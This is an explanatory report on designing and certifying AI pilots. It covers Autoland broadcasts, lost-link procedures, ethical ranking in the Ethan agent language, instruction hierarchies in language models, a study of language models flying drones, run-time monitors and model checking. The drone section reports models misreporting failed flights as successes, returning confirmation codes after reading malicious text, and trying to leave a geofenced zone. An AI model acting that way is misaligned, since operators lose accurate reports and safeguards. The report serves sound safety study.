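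Neither pilot was incapacitated. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports that they deliberately left the system in control, although it sent automated messages that they were incapacitated. The FAA said the pilot had lost communication with controllers, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025). AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* reported that US accident investigators had not yet decided whether to investigate, so most public detail comes from the operator.

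According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland System* (2020), a notice to controllers, the aircraft usually broadcasts its call sign, the words "pilot incapacitation", its position, the chosen airport and runway, and the minutes to landing. The notice warns that the aircraft may not answer controllers, and that the system doesn't account for closed runways or equipment on a runway when it chooses an airport. Controllers therefore have to clear the way. The King Air's operator thanked the airport and the Denver controllers for their help. AIN also quotes a man saying, "We're not sure when it's going to be open," which suggests the runway or the airport closed for a time.

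An AI pilot should broadcast only what it can confirm. The aircraft over Colorado broadcast "pilot incapacitation", which was a guess built into the software, and it was wrong. "Automatic landing in progress" would have been true. The error caused no reported harm, but a controller who believes such a message might not try to speak to a crew who can hear.

### The controllers' objections

IFATCA's *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a paper for the federation's April conference, supports autonomous emergency systems because they are likely to save lives. It warns controllers not to expect an aircraft under emergency automatic control to comply with their orders. Autoland can follow a resolution advisory, but it selects its own route. The pilots can take back control at any time by disconnecting the autopilot.

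IFATCA's main complaint is that ICAO has no standard for these systems, so each manufacturer decides how its own behaves:

- Garmin's system normally flies straight and level for 25 seconds before it turns and descends towards its chosen airport.
- Dassault's emergency descent begins with a 90-degree left turn and goes down to 15,000 feet.
- The Airbus A350's system keeps a selected heading or moves about three nautical miles to the right of its planned route, and normally descends to about 10,000 feet.

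Twenty-five seconds is far less than the four minutes that controllers wanted after a lost link. Acting that quickly makes sense if the pilot is dying, but an uncrewed aircraft that has only lost its link can wait.

IFATCA also describes SOLO, a European research project on airliners whose only pilot becomes incapacitated. In its trials, the aircraft spent seven minutes on a path known to controllers if it was cruising, or three minutes if it was near the destination. The aircraft broadcasts its first message several times, but the project hasn't considered having it repeat a message when a controller asks it to "say again". The project also hasn't settled who is responsible for keeping other traffic away. IFATCA called the simulations unrealistically "perfect" and expects controllers' real workload to be higher.

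Controllers' representatives told SOLO that the fastest route was best, because an aircraft causes more disturbance the longer it stays in the air. Designers can avoid long detours without making the aircraft improvise if they choose the shortest route that controllers will already know about. Under IFATCA's draft policy, emergency systems should likewise follow ICAO's procedures for conventionally piloted aircraft.

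### When an old order stops binding

A clearance stays in force, however old it is, until a controller replaces it, the aircraft completes it, or a rule ends it. The first three rows below follow from the American rule for radio failure.

| Last order | When it stops binding | What the aircraft does next |
|---|---|---|
| Fly heading 210 | When the AI pilot concludes that the radio has failed | Flies straight to the point or route the heading was meant to reach |
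| Maintain 7,000 feet | While a higher minimum or expected altitude applies | Climbs, then returns to 7,000 feet |
| Hold here, expect further clearance at 14:20 | At 14:20 | Leaves to begin the approach |
| Take off no later than 14:20 | At 14:20 | Stays on the ground and asks for a new clearance |
| Remote pilot's command to turn | At the expiry time in the command, or when the aircraft declares the link lost | Continues on its cleared or preset route |

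Headings become outdated soonest because a controller gives one expecting to follow it with another. If the aircraft kept flying the heading, it could eventually reach a mountain or another airport's traffic. The expiry time in the last row is a design choice. It might be ten seconds for a turn, so that a command delayed in the network expires before it can do damage.

The protection that controllers give a silent aircraft also runs out. For 30 minutes after the aircraft was due, American controllers without radar restrict or stop any traffic it could affect. They may then resume normal traffic if the other pilots or operators agree. An AI pilot that circled for 40 minutes waiting for better weather could arrive after other aircraft had started using the approach again.

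The AI pilot may also deviate from its last clearance to avoid danger, such as a storm that has since grown on its route, as it could with a working radio. It should broadcast the deviation even if it hears no answer, because its transmitter may still work.

### Ten minutes from landing

Suppose an uncrewed cargo aircraft has 25 nautical miles left to fly to a busy airport, ten minutes at 150 knots, when its command link fails. Its software can broadcast messages but can't understand replies, so without the remote pilot it can't receive orders. Its last clearance was to complete a published arrival route and descend to 4,000 feet.

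| Minutes after the failure | What the aircraft does | What people on the ground do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Continues the arrival and tries to reconnect | The remote pilot telephones the controllers |
| 0.5 | Sets 7400 and broadcasts its route, runway and landing time | The controller opens the stored lost-link procedure |
| 1 to 3 | Completes the arrival and levels off at 4,000 feet | Controllers move other arrivals and hold departures |
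| 3 | Turns towards the initial approach fix | Controllers check that it has turned as expected |
| 5 | Begins the published approach | The tower keeps the runway empty |
| 6 | Regains the link but continues the approach | The remote pilot and controller discuss what to do |
| 9 | Is about 800 feet up, and from here accepts only an order to go around | The tower checks the runway again |
| 10 | Lands and stops on the runway | The tower keeps the runway closed until a vehicle tows the aircraft away |

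The turn at minute 3 comes two and a half minutes after the code, less than the four minutes that Thompson's controllers wanted. But those controllers were handling high-altitude traffic, and here controllers can already tell from the published procedure when to expect the turn. Waiting four minutes from the code would take the aircraft 3.75 nautical miles past the end of the arrival.

Closing the runway early delays other traffic. In the SOLO trials, Germany's air traffic control provider, DFS, tested stopping other runway traffic when the aircraft was 25 nautical miles away. The Spanish research centre CRIDA suggested 50. At 150 knots, the runway would be closed for ten or twenty minutes before the landing.

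When the link returns at minute 6, two commands arrive with valid codes. The first is a right turn that the remote pilot sent just before the link failed. It has expired, so the AI pilot discards it. The second is a new command to leave the approach and hold so that the remote pilot can check the aircraft's systems. That could be sensible, but controllers may have moved other traffic into the airspace where the aircraft would hold.

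The AI pilot continues the approach, reports that the link is back and replies that it needs a clearance to hold. If the controller agrees before minute 9, the aircraft leaves the approach. Otherwise it lands. The AI pilot keeps transponder code 7400 set until the controller assigns another, because the link could fail again.

If the remote pilot instead reports a vehicle on the runway, the AI pilot goes around at once, without waiting for a clearance. It follows the published missed approach, which is the climb and route that controllers expect from any aircraft that abandons a landing there.

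## Writing the ranking into software

When the cargo aircraft regained its link, it discarded one of the remote pilot's commands, queried another and was ready to obey a third immediately. Programmers could produce this behaviour in three ways. They could write explicit rules for comparing actions, train a language model to rank the people who instruct it, or let a complex program fly the aircraft while a much simpler one blocks its dangerous commands. Each method suits a different part of the work, so an AI pilot will probably need all three.

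### Rules that compare plans

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, describe Ethan, a programming language for agents that control unmanned aircraft. An agent is a program that chooses its own actions. An Ethan agent has:

- beliefs, which are its information about itself and its surroundings, such as "the brakes have failed", and may be wrong;
- goals, such as completing a mission;
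- plans, which a programmer normally writes before the flight. Each plan names the event that triggers it, the beliefs that must hold before it can start, and the steps to take.

The agent's normal plans comply with the rules of the air, and it carries out one whose conditions hold. If no plan applies, or the one it tried is not working, the agent requests new ones from a separate route planner. The planner marks each new plan with the ethical concerns it might violate, such as "do not collide with people". Each concern has a rank, with a higher number for a worse violation. The concerns depend on the phase of flight, because moving ten metres to the left may hurt someone when the aircraft is on the ground but is usually harmless in the air.

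The agent then compares the plans:

1. It finds the highest-ranked concern that each plan violates, and prefers the plan for which that rank is lowest.
2. If two plans tie, it prefers the one that violates fewer concerns of that rank.
3. If they still tie, it compares the number of violations at the next rank down, and so on.

This is a form of strict priority, but it treats each concern as either violated or not, regardless of how severe or probable the violation is. The result therefore depends heavily on when the planner marks a concern as violated. Almost every plan carries some risk to people, so an AI pilot's planner should mark "do not collide with people" as violated only when the risk exceeds the fixed threshold.

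### Three ways off a runway

In one example, an unmanned aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A crewed aircraft is crossing the runway ahead. There are lights on both sides of the runway, and an airport worker has strayed onto the ground to the right. The planner offers three routes.

| Route | Concerns it might violate, with ranks | Highest rank |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to own aircraft (1), collision with airport hardware (2) | 2 |
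| Turn right | Damage to own aircraft (1), collision with people (3) | 3 |
| Continue straight on | Collision with a crewed aircraft (4) | 4 |

The agent turns left and probably breaks some lights. A rule that only counted violations would have sent it straight on, because that route violates one concern and the others violate two.

The printed program numbers the four concerns in reverse order, with 4 for damage to the agent's own aircraft and 1 for hitting the crewed aircraft. With those numbers, the paper's comparison rule would make the aircraft fly straight on. This may be only an error in the printed listing, but it shows how easily someone could reverse a ranking.

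Dennis and colleagues verified a different example, in which an intruder approaches head-on. The agent first turns right, as the rules of the air require. If the intruder keeps coming, the agent must choose between turning left, returning to base and making an emergency landing. The researchers used model checking, which explores every possible run of a program, and let the intruder appear or disappear at any time. They proved that whenever the chosen plan violated a concern, every untried alternative violated one at least as serious. Each proof took less than half a minute and covered 54 states of the program. An AI pilot would have far more states, and they leave open how well the method scales.

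The proof also takes the planner's marks and the programmer's ranks as given, so in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) claim only that the agent picks the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs".

Rules that look sensible can be wrong. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a smart-home program that would not evacuate people from a fire. It followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The program scored people's safety at +10 and having the lights on at −1, because lights use resources. People needed the lights to find their way out in the dark, so the program treated the lights as a bad means to a good effect and ruled out the evacuation. An AI pilot with the same principle, and a small penalty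 for leaving a clearance, could not leave its clearance to avoid a collision.

Dennis and Fisher therefore recommend checking both whether the program follows its ranking and whether the ranking gives the right answer in particular scenarios. For example, they checked every combination of four possible landing sites to confirm that an aircraft low on fuel would land on a public road only if no empty field was available.

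### Adding orders to the ranking

Ethan's examples don't cover obeying orders, but Dennis and Fisher describe a related program, a robot controller that ranks its options by Asimov's laws, with obedience second. They verified that the controller broke the third law, which is to protect itself, only when every other option broke the first or second.

Obedience could go into the brake-failure ranking above damage to property and below harm to people. The ranks would then be 1 for the agent's own aircraft, 2 for airport hardware, 3 for disobeying an order, 4 for people and 5 for a crewed aircraft. Suppose the tower controller has not seen the member of staff and orders the aircraft to turn right. Turning left violates a concern of rank 3, but turning right violates one of rank 4, so the aircraft still turns left. If nobody is standing there, turning right only risks the aircraft and the lights,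 so the agent obeys. If obedience were at the top, as in Dubot's shorter set of rules, the agent would turn right even with the member of staff there.

It is more important to change when the agent consults the ranking. Ethan consults it only when it has no normal, lawful plans left. Carrying out a controller's order to descend is a lawful plan, so the agent would descend towards the traffic at 33,000 feet without comparing any alternatives. The simplest remedy is to make "the harm check found no danger" a condition of every plan that carries out an order. If the check finds danger, the normal plan no longer applies, and the agent requests alternatives and ranks them.

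Ethan also does not try the same plan twice for the same goal. That makes sense for a turn that failed to evade an intruder, but a descent that the aircraft broke off because of traffic may be safe fifteen minutes later. The AI pilot should be able to try the descent again once the traffic has gone.

Each phase of flight has its own ranking, and Ethan is built on the assumption that only one phase applies at a time. But an aircraft with smoke on board may also have a fighter beside it. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that if two situations overlap, the agent may be unable to compare a concern found only in one ranking with one found only in the other. Designers would have to find these combinations and rank the concerns in them before the flight.

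### Language models that rank their instructions

A language model can handle requests that no programmer anticipated, but its instructions and the documents it reads both reach it as text. An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of that text, and developers train the model to follow the higher-ranked source when two conflict.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes its ranking in a document called the Model Spec. In the edition of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) set out these levels, from highest to lowest:

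1. root: fixed rules that nobody can override in a conversation;
2. system: rules and messages from OpenAI;
3. developer: instructions from the company that builds a product on the model;
4. user: instructions from the person using the product;
5. guideline: defaults that the context alone can override.

Text from tools, such as search results, has no authority unless a higher-level instruction delegates some to it. A later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level.

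OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI still sets the boundaries, developers direct their products within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged", but noted a new section on supporting human oversight, correction and shutdown.

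This ranking would need several changes for an aircraft. A controller's words would probably reach the model through speech recognition software, so the ranking would treat them as text from a tool, with no authority. The designer would have to delegate authority to them explicitly, and only after other software had checked the sender. Under the 2025 edition, the model should default to inaction when two root-level rules conflict, but an aircraft that does nothing keeps flying towards whatever is ahead. In the new edition, the principle of controlling side effects has moved from root to user level, where a user can override it. On an aircraft, side effects include the danger a turn creates for other traffic, so no dispatcher should be able to override this principle.

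Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* is the final authority on the company's vision for Claude, and Anthropic aims to make its other guidance and training consistent with it. Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. An AI pilot probably needs something closer to rules, because controllers have to predict what it will do. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. Anthropic also warns in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that Claude's outputs may not always adhere to it.

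OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) likewise acknowledges that training can lag behind the Spec, can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and can never cover every situation. A model may also behave correctly in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently in a new situation.

### How reliably models keep the ranking

McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), of the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 configurations of language models in *IH-Benchmark*. Their 2,323 conflict scenarios set a lower-ranked instruction against a higher-ranked one. For example, a user might ask for a word that the system's instructions forbid. Overall compliance with the higher-ranked instruction ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, models complied with it in 84.6% of cases when the lower-ranked instruction came from the user, but in only 69.6% when it came through a tool.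 The tool result is more worrying for an AI pilot, which would receive nearly everything through tools.

For an aircraft fleet, even the best score would be too low. Suppose the fleet receives 50,000 orders a day and 1 in 1,000 conflicts with something of higher rank. With a score of 97.8%, the AI pilots would follow the wrong instruction about once a day, and with 69.6%, about fifteen times. The real error rate might be lower, because the researchers wrote the scenarios to challenge the models.

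Some models do not seem to have learned the ranking. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compared eight models on conflicts over formatting, wording and style. Some favoured the system's instructions, some favoured the user's, and some were unaffected by which source an instruction came from. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, but the researchers could predict from its internal activity which instruction it would follow. By altering that activity, they raised its compliance with the system's instructions from 13% to 53%, though they tested this on only four conflicts.

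*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a finer ranking. It describes a fixed number of levels as a bottleneck and instead attaches a number to each instruction. The model must follow the instruction with the higher number, wherever it appears in the text. This would suit the authority table, since the same controller's words can be binding in one class of airspace and only advice in another. The software that checks the sender should assign the number, so that nobody can raise their own rank just by claiming a higher one.

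Tests of such a system also need to catch needless refusals. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) introduces about 1,750 test cases that cover all ten pairs of five instruction levels. Some replace the conflicting text with compatible text, which a model should not refuse. Language may also affect whether a model follows the ranking. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) presents a test in which the competing instructions can be in different languages, as might happen if a controller speaks French and the operator's instructions are in English.

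### Language models flying drones

In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) let language models fly drones. A model on the ground received a mission in plain English and called functions such as "take off" or "fly to this point". A server checked every call before sending it to the drone's autopilot, which kept the aircraft stable. They used flight records to score 1,037 flights, 1,010 of them simulated. Most of the simulated flights were spread across eleven models and two common autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4.

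Eight of the eleven models passed at least 90% of six routine missions on ArduPilot, and seven did so on PX4. These missions included flying a square and returning to the launch point. The table shows one of the routine missions and three others.

| Mission | Result |
|---|---|
| Take off, hold for about ten seconds and land | All 110 flights reached the height and landed, but only 26 held for between eight and twelve seconds |
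| Find the nearest hospital with a map service, fly there and return | 37 of 51 passed |
| Start, supervise and land a long survey flight | 3 of 9 passed |
| Fly to a point 50 km away, outside the permitted zone | All 110 flights stayed inside the zone |

If the holding time had counted, only one model would have reached 90% on ArduPilot, and three on PX4. A language model has no clock and can wait only by making another call, and each call typically took between 0.6 and 3.1 seconds.

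In the last mission, the models declined the order in 48 flights. In the other 62 they tried to leave the zone, and each time the server blocked the command with a geofence, a boundary stored in the server that no argument from the model could change. In comparison flights on a similar server without a geofence, the aircraft left the zone in 9 of 30.

Another safeguard worked less well. Before running a dangerous command, the server required the model to confirm it by returning a code. Some models that had received malicious text returned the code, and the command ran. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that a person should confirm such commands through a channel the model cannot read or write. A decision to overrule an AI pilot's refusal would need to be confirmed in the same way.

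The models also reported 62 of the 124 failed flights as successes. In 23 of those 62, the server had sent a true message that was easy to misread, most often "success" when the autopilot had accepted a movement command but the aircraft had not yet moved. An AI pilot should therefore report "level at 31,000 feet" only when the altimeter shows it, not when the flight controls have accepted the command.

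The real flights used small quadcopters inside netted cages, with a safety pilot who could cut the motors. Of 27 scored flights, 25 passed. Models from five companies also completed an unscripted task, although some needed several attempts. They rolled an imaginary die to choose a direction, flew one metre that way and landed.

The pass rates are probably too high, because the researchers reran some failed flights but never reran passing ones to replace their scores. They also wrote all the tests themselves. An ordinary script with no language model passed all eight routine and safety missions it flew on ArduPilot, faster and with exact timing. The models were useful mainly when the task was not fixed in advance, as in the search for a hospital.

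### A monitor that can take over

The geofence is an example of a run-time monitor, a simple program that limits what a complex one can do while it operates. ASTM International's standard F3269 describes this approach for aircraft. Auto GCAS on the F-16 does something similar for a human pilot. A typical monitor uses much the same test as Singletary and colleagues' F-16 software. At least once a second, it checks whether a backup manoeuvre could still keep the aircraft within its limits if the AI pilot's command went through until the next check. If not, the monitor blocks the command entirely rather than blending it with the backup manoeuvre, and a recovery function takes over. The AI pilot regains control once the aircraft is well inside its limits. The margin for returning control should be larger than the one that triggered the switch, or control could pass back and forth every second.

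Suppose a fault makes the AI pilot accept the descent to 31,000 feet, and the monitor has to keep the aircraft 1,000 feet above the traffic at 33,000. At 2,000 feet a minute, the aircraft loses 33 feet each second. Levelling off at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity takes about four seconds, during which the aircraft loses another 69 feet. If the monitor checks once a second, it must take over slightly above 34,100 feet to stop the descent at 34,000.

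Ramos Silva and Burke point out that their server mostly blocks commands, whereas F3269 describes a monitor that hands control to a recovery function. Blocking is usually enough for a quadcopter, which can hover. An airliner also needs the recovery function, because blocking a turn leaves it on its present course, which may be dangerous.

A monitor's main weakness is that it protects only against the dangers it was built to detect. The drone server's geofence would not stop a drone from hitting someone inside the permitted zone. It also works only for commands that pass through the server, so a second ground station connected directly to the drone could bypass it. A monitor can also fail on the dangers it was built to detect. At Paris, a monitor using the wrong altimeter setting would have failed to detect the ground, and the original MCAS software took over because of a single faulty sensor.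 Even a simple monitor can contain mistakes. The researchers found several in their own, including a height check that could have hidden a breach of the geofence.

The monitors may also conflict with each other. If a helicopter approaches a drone at the edge of its zone, the collision monitor may need to steer the drone across the geofence. The monitors therefore need their own order of precedence, with a resolution advisory ranked above a geofence.

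A monitor that keeps the aircraft clear of terrain and traffic does not ensure that the AI pilot obeys controllers, since the AI pilot could ignore every controller and still stay clear of both for hours. A second monitor could compare the flight path with the last confirmed clearance. If the two differ, it should alert the remote pilot and the controller instead of taking over, because the AI pilot may have a good reason to depart from the clearance.

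### Dividing the work

| Task | Best method | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a controller's speech into a record | Language model | People phrase the same order in many ways |
| Checking the sender, the handover and the authority table | Explicit rules | Designers know the right answers in advance |
| Choosing between obeying, refusing and offering an alternative | Explicit rules, as in Ethan | Programmers can check many combinations before the flight |
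| Explaining a refusal to the remote pilot | Language model | The questions vary, and a few seconds' delay does little harm |
| Keeping clear of terrain and traffic | Monitor and collision avoidance system | The answer must come quickly and on time |
| Detecting a departure from a clearance | Second monitor, which only alerts | The departure may be justified |

Regulators may still not accept the language model's jobs. Ramos Silva and Burke report that EASA's draft guidance would treat a large general-purpose model as an off-the-shelf component, and would not let it contribute to any hazard worse than a slight degradation. A misheard level could cause a collision, so the designer would have to show that the readback and the harm check catch such errors, or use a smaller speech program that is easier to test.

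Suppose an aircraft built this way is at 35,000 feet, with traffic at 33,000, when the controller orders it down to 31,000. The language model turns the speech into a record, and the rules confirm that the order comes from the controller in charge. The harm check detects the traffic, so the normal plan to descend no longer applies. The AI pilot then compares three plans. Endangering people has a rank of 3, offering the controller nothing has a rank of 2, and not carrying out the order in full has a rank of 1.

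| Plan | Ranks of the concerns it violates |
|---|---|
| Descend to 31,000 feet | 3 |
| Stay at 35,000 feet and offer 34,000 | 1 |
| Stay at 35,000 feet and offer nothing | 2 and 1 |

The second plan wins. If the ranking had only one concern for disobedience, the last two plans would tie, because Ethan's rule does not measure how far a plan falls short of the order.

A fixed template produces the refusal and the offer of 34,000 feet. If the controller accepts, the AI pilot reads back the new level and starts down. If a fault leaves 31,000 feet as the target in the flight controls, the monitor will level the aircraft off at 34,000 feet.

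## Testing whether the aircraft obeys and refuses as intended

An aircraft that stops its descent at 34,000 feet has handled one order correctly. Before it carries anyone, its makers have to show that it does four things reliably:

- It carries out valid orders correctly. An aircraft that accepts "descend to 31,000 feet" and levels off at 30,000 fails here.
- It rejects orders from people who are not entitled to give them.
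- It refuses dangerous orders.
- It does not refuse safe ones.

The makers have to test all four together, because the same behaviour can pass one test and fail another. The software could avoid carrying out any dangerous order by refusing all orders, or avoid refusing any safe order by obeying anyone on the radio.

### How model checking works

Ordinary testing tries some of the ways a program could run. Model checking tries all of them. It tests a property, which is a statement that should hold, such as "the aircraft never taxis without clearance":

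1. An engineer writes the property in formal logic.
2. The checker runs the program one step at a time. After each step it examines the program's state, meaning everything the program has stored at that moment, and tests whether the property holds.
3. Where the next event could go more than one way, perhaps because a clearance may or may not arrive, the checker follows one branch to its end, then goes back and follows the others.
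4. If the property fails, the checker stops and prints the steps that led there. If it runs out of branches, the property holds in every possible run.

If three yes-or-no inputs can change at every step, there are eight combinations per step and more than a billion possible sequences after ten steps. A checker saves work by skipping states it has already visited, but a complicated program can still have too many states for any computer to check.

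In the properties below, □ means "always", ◇ means "now or at some later time", and B ("believes") means that the program has stored something as true.

### Properties about clearances

Webster, Cameron and colleagues (2014), in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, checked an agent that controls a simulated unmanned aircraft from one parking position to another. The agent, called the Executive, has beliefs, goals and plans, like Ethan. It decides when to taxi, where to fly and when to avoid traffic, while a separate flight control system moves the controls. The Executive polls seven subsystems in turn for updates, including the air traffic control radio, the traffic sensor and the fuel gauge.

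The researchers wrote 23 properties. Eight came from the UK's rules of the air and 15 from airmanship, the good practice that people expect of a competent pilot, which the researchers drew from interviews with experts. One rule forbids taxiing without permission, and they expressed it, along with its equivalents for the runway, in three formulas:

□(B taxying ⇒ B taxiClearanceGiven)

□(B lineUp ⇒ B lineUpClearanceGiven)

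□(B takeOff ⇒ B takeOffClearanceGiven)

In words, whenever the Executive believes it is taxiing, it also believes it has clearance to taxi, and likewise for lining up and taking off. Because these formulas concern beliefs, proving them does not show that the Executive actually has clearance. The coast guard captain at Haneda would have satisfied the formula about lining up, because the captain believed the controller had given permission.

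Another property covers the duty to pay attention to controllers:

□◇ B polled(atc)

This means that however long the flight lasts, the Executive will always check the radio again. It proves that the Executive keeps listening, but not that it obeys. None of the 23 properties requires it to fly a heading or level that a controller has assigned, so the makers of an AI pilot would need to add some. For an order to fly at level *L*, they might write:

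□(B ordered(*L*) ∧ B entitled(sender) ∧ B safe(*L*) ⇒ ◇(B at(*L*) ∨ B cancelled(*L*)))

The AI pilot must eventually reach the level unless something cancels the order, such as a later instruction or a new danger. Without this exception, the property would fail whenever a controller changed their mind.

"Eventually" is also too weak for emergencies. Webster and colleagues used a single formula for three collision rules, including the duty to avoid a collision even when flying with a clearance. The formula states that if the Executive believes there is an intruder, the Executive will eventually switch to its emergency avoidance phase. An aircraft that switched an hour later would satisfy this formula. Some model checkers can handle deadlines, such as "within 5 seconds", and an AI pilot's response to a resolution advisory would need a deadline.

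### A property that failed

Some of the properties did not hold at first. One required the Executive to delete each fuel reading eventually, so that it would never hold an old reading and a new one at the same time. If it held both, it might accept a route that the aircraft had too little fuel to fly.

The checker found a violation in under six minutes. It printed a state in which the aircraft had landed and parked at Sumburgh, in Shetland, but the Executive still held a fuel reading of 200 litres. The researchers found that the Executive received fuel readings at three points in the mission but deleted them at only two, because the programmers had forgotten the reading taken before first taxiing. Adding one instruction to one plan fixed the fault. The researchers ran the checker again, and it found no errors after almost two hours and 365 states.

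Simulated flights had missed this mistake because the aircraft always had plenty of fuel. An AI pilot could make a similar mistake with clearances. If a controller replaced a clearance to 31,000 feet with one to 33,000 and the software kept both, it might return to the wrong one after a resolution advisory.

### Staying 500 feet apart

One rule forbids an aircraft from flying within 500 feet of any person, vessel, vehicle or structure. The researchers applied it to other aircraft too. Their first model didn't include distances, so they could prove only that the Executive reacts to an alert from the traffic sensor. They built a second model with positions, headings and speeds, in which an intruder approaches head-on at the same height and never turns. The Executive turns the aircraft right when the sensor detects the intruder, and turns it back once the intruder is out of range.

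The checker tested sensor ranges from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in one-metre steps and confirmed that the two aircraft never came within 500 feet of each other.

The researchers also compared the model with a more detailed flight simulator, using the 20,000-foot range:

| | Smallest separation |
|---|---|
| Model with instant turns | 1,129 feet |
| Model with gradual turns | 929 feet |
| Flight simulator | 820 feet |

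The property still held after gradual turns were added, but the model still overestimated the separation by 109 feet. If it had predicted 550 feet in another encounter, the proof would have succeeded even though the simulator might have shown about 440 feet.

Adding detail to a model can also make a proof less general. In the simple model, the intruder alert is either on or off, and the checker tries both. In a model that tracks positions, the alert never sounds if no intruder approaches head-on, so the checker never tests the response. Webster and colleagues suggest using several models with different amounts of detail.

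All these proofs cover the Executive's decisions and assume that the sensors are always accurate, that the route planner chooses routes that avoid other aircraft, and that the flight control system flies those routes correctly. The researchers note that model checking can include inaccurate sensors, but they left these out. With an error like the wrong altimeter setting at Paris, an agent could satisfy every property about terrain while flying 280 feet lower than its altimeter indicated.

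### Why the rules of the air resist logic

An earlier study by Webster, Fisher and colleagues, *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, checked only three rules from a document of about 15,000 words. Two of them could conflict. An aircraft must turn right to avoid one approaching head-on, but near an aerodrome it must make all turns to the left unless told otherwise. The researchers deliberately removed the priority between these two rules, so that the aircraft would begin to turn right and then turn left again, and the checker found the error.

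Many rules also have unwritten exceptions. If an approaching aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, and a sensible pilot would turn left too. When the researchers enabled their agent to do the same, it broke the rule about turning right, so they had to rewrite the property. A failed property can therefore mean that either the program or the property is wrong. The property "never obey an order from an unverified sender" would also need rewriting, because an AI pilot should obey an unverified call to go around at 200 feet and query it afterwards.

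Vague words in the rules are even harder to test. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) points out that replacing "pilot" with "autonomous system" in the regulations leaves them just as imprecise. Its example is a German traffic rule that no following road user "shall be endangered" when a car changes lanes to overtake. Researchers had to decide what "endangered" meant before they could express the rule in logic. When human drivers are tested, an examiner interprets the rules. If an AI pilot's designers translate "absolutely necessary in the interests of safety" into a risk above 1 in a billion, a proof can show that the software applies that threshold, but a regulator still has to decide whether it matches what the law means.

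Sogokon and colleagues add that nobody can yet formalise requirements that refer to a pilot's level of skill. The choice of logic also limits which requirements can be formalised. Webster and colleagues' logic can express "the remote pilot eventually takes control" but not "it is always possible for the remote pilot to take control". A regulator would probably want the second property, which other logics can express.

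Formalisation may still be possible. Webster and colleagues mention a master's thesis that expressed sixty rules of the air in the same kind of logic. But Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* that it was not yet possible to turn written standards into specifications that checking tools could use.

### Rule-based and learned software

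A checker can examine the Executive because programmers wrote its plans and those plans produce a manageable number of states. When a property fails, the programmers can find the faulty line and fix it.

Speech recognition software has no such plans. Its behaviour depends on millions of numbers set by training, and its input is sound, which varies endlessly. Engineers can prove limited facts about some small neural networks, but for a large one they mostly have to measure its error rate on a sample of speech. The result applies only to speech like that in the sample, so software that rarely mishears controllers in Ohio may still often mishear controllers in Marseille. Retraining the software to correct one mistake can introduce others, so engineers then have to repeat the whole test.

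An AI pilot that combines the two needs both kinds of evidence. A proof might show that the decision is always right if the stored order is right. But if the speech software stores the wrong order one time in a thousand, the aircraft will still sometimes do the wrong thing.

Counting errors can also miss correct decisions made for the wrong reasons. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, argues that trust in autonomous agents depends on how they use their knowledge in decisions as well as on how they behave. For example, a learned harm check might refuse a descent because most descents at that waypoint were dangerous in its training data, not because it detected the traffic below. It would pass the test but might accept an equally dangerous descent elsewhere.

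### Three million trials

Suppose an AI pilot gets through *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* is close to e^(−*pn*). The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, so *pn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The makers therefore need about three million trials with no failures to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in a million. The table applies this to the fleet from the earlier examples, which receives 50,000 orders a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is dangerous.

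| Failure | Highest acceptable rate | Failure-free trials needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a safe order | 1 in a million safe orders | 3 million safe orders | 60 days |
| Obeying a dangerous order | 1 in 100 dangerous orders | 300 dangerous orders | About 20 months |
| Obeying a dangerous order | 1 in 1,000 dangerous orders | 3,000 dangerous orders | About 16 years |
| Fatal collision caused by an order | 1 in a billion orders | 3 billion orders | About 164 years |

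A single test aircraft that received 200 orders a day would need 41 years for the top row alone.

Even a good aircraft may fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 10 million, ten times better than required, it still has about a 26% chance of at least one failure in three million trials. With one failure, the makers need about 4.7 million trials in total to support the same claim. If they fix the software, they arguably have to start again, because the earlier trials tested a different program.

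### Simulation and flight tests

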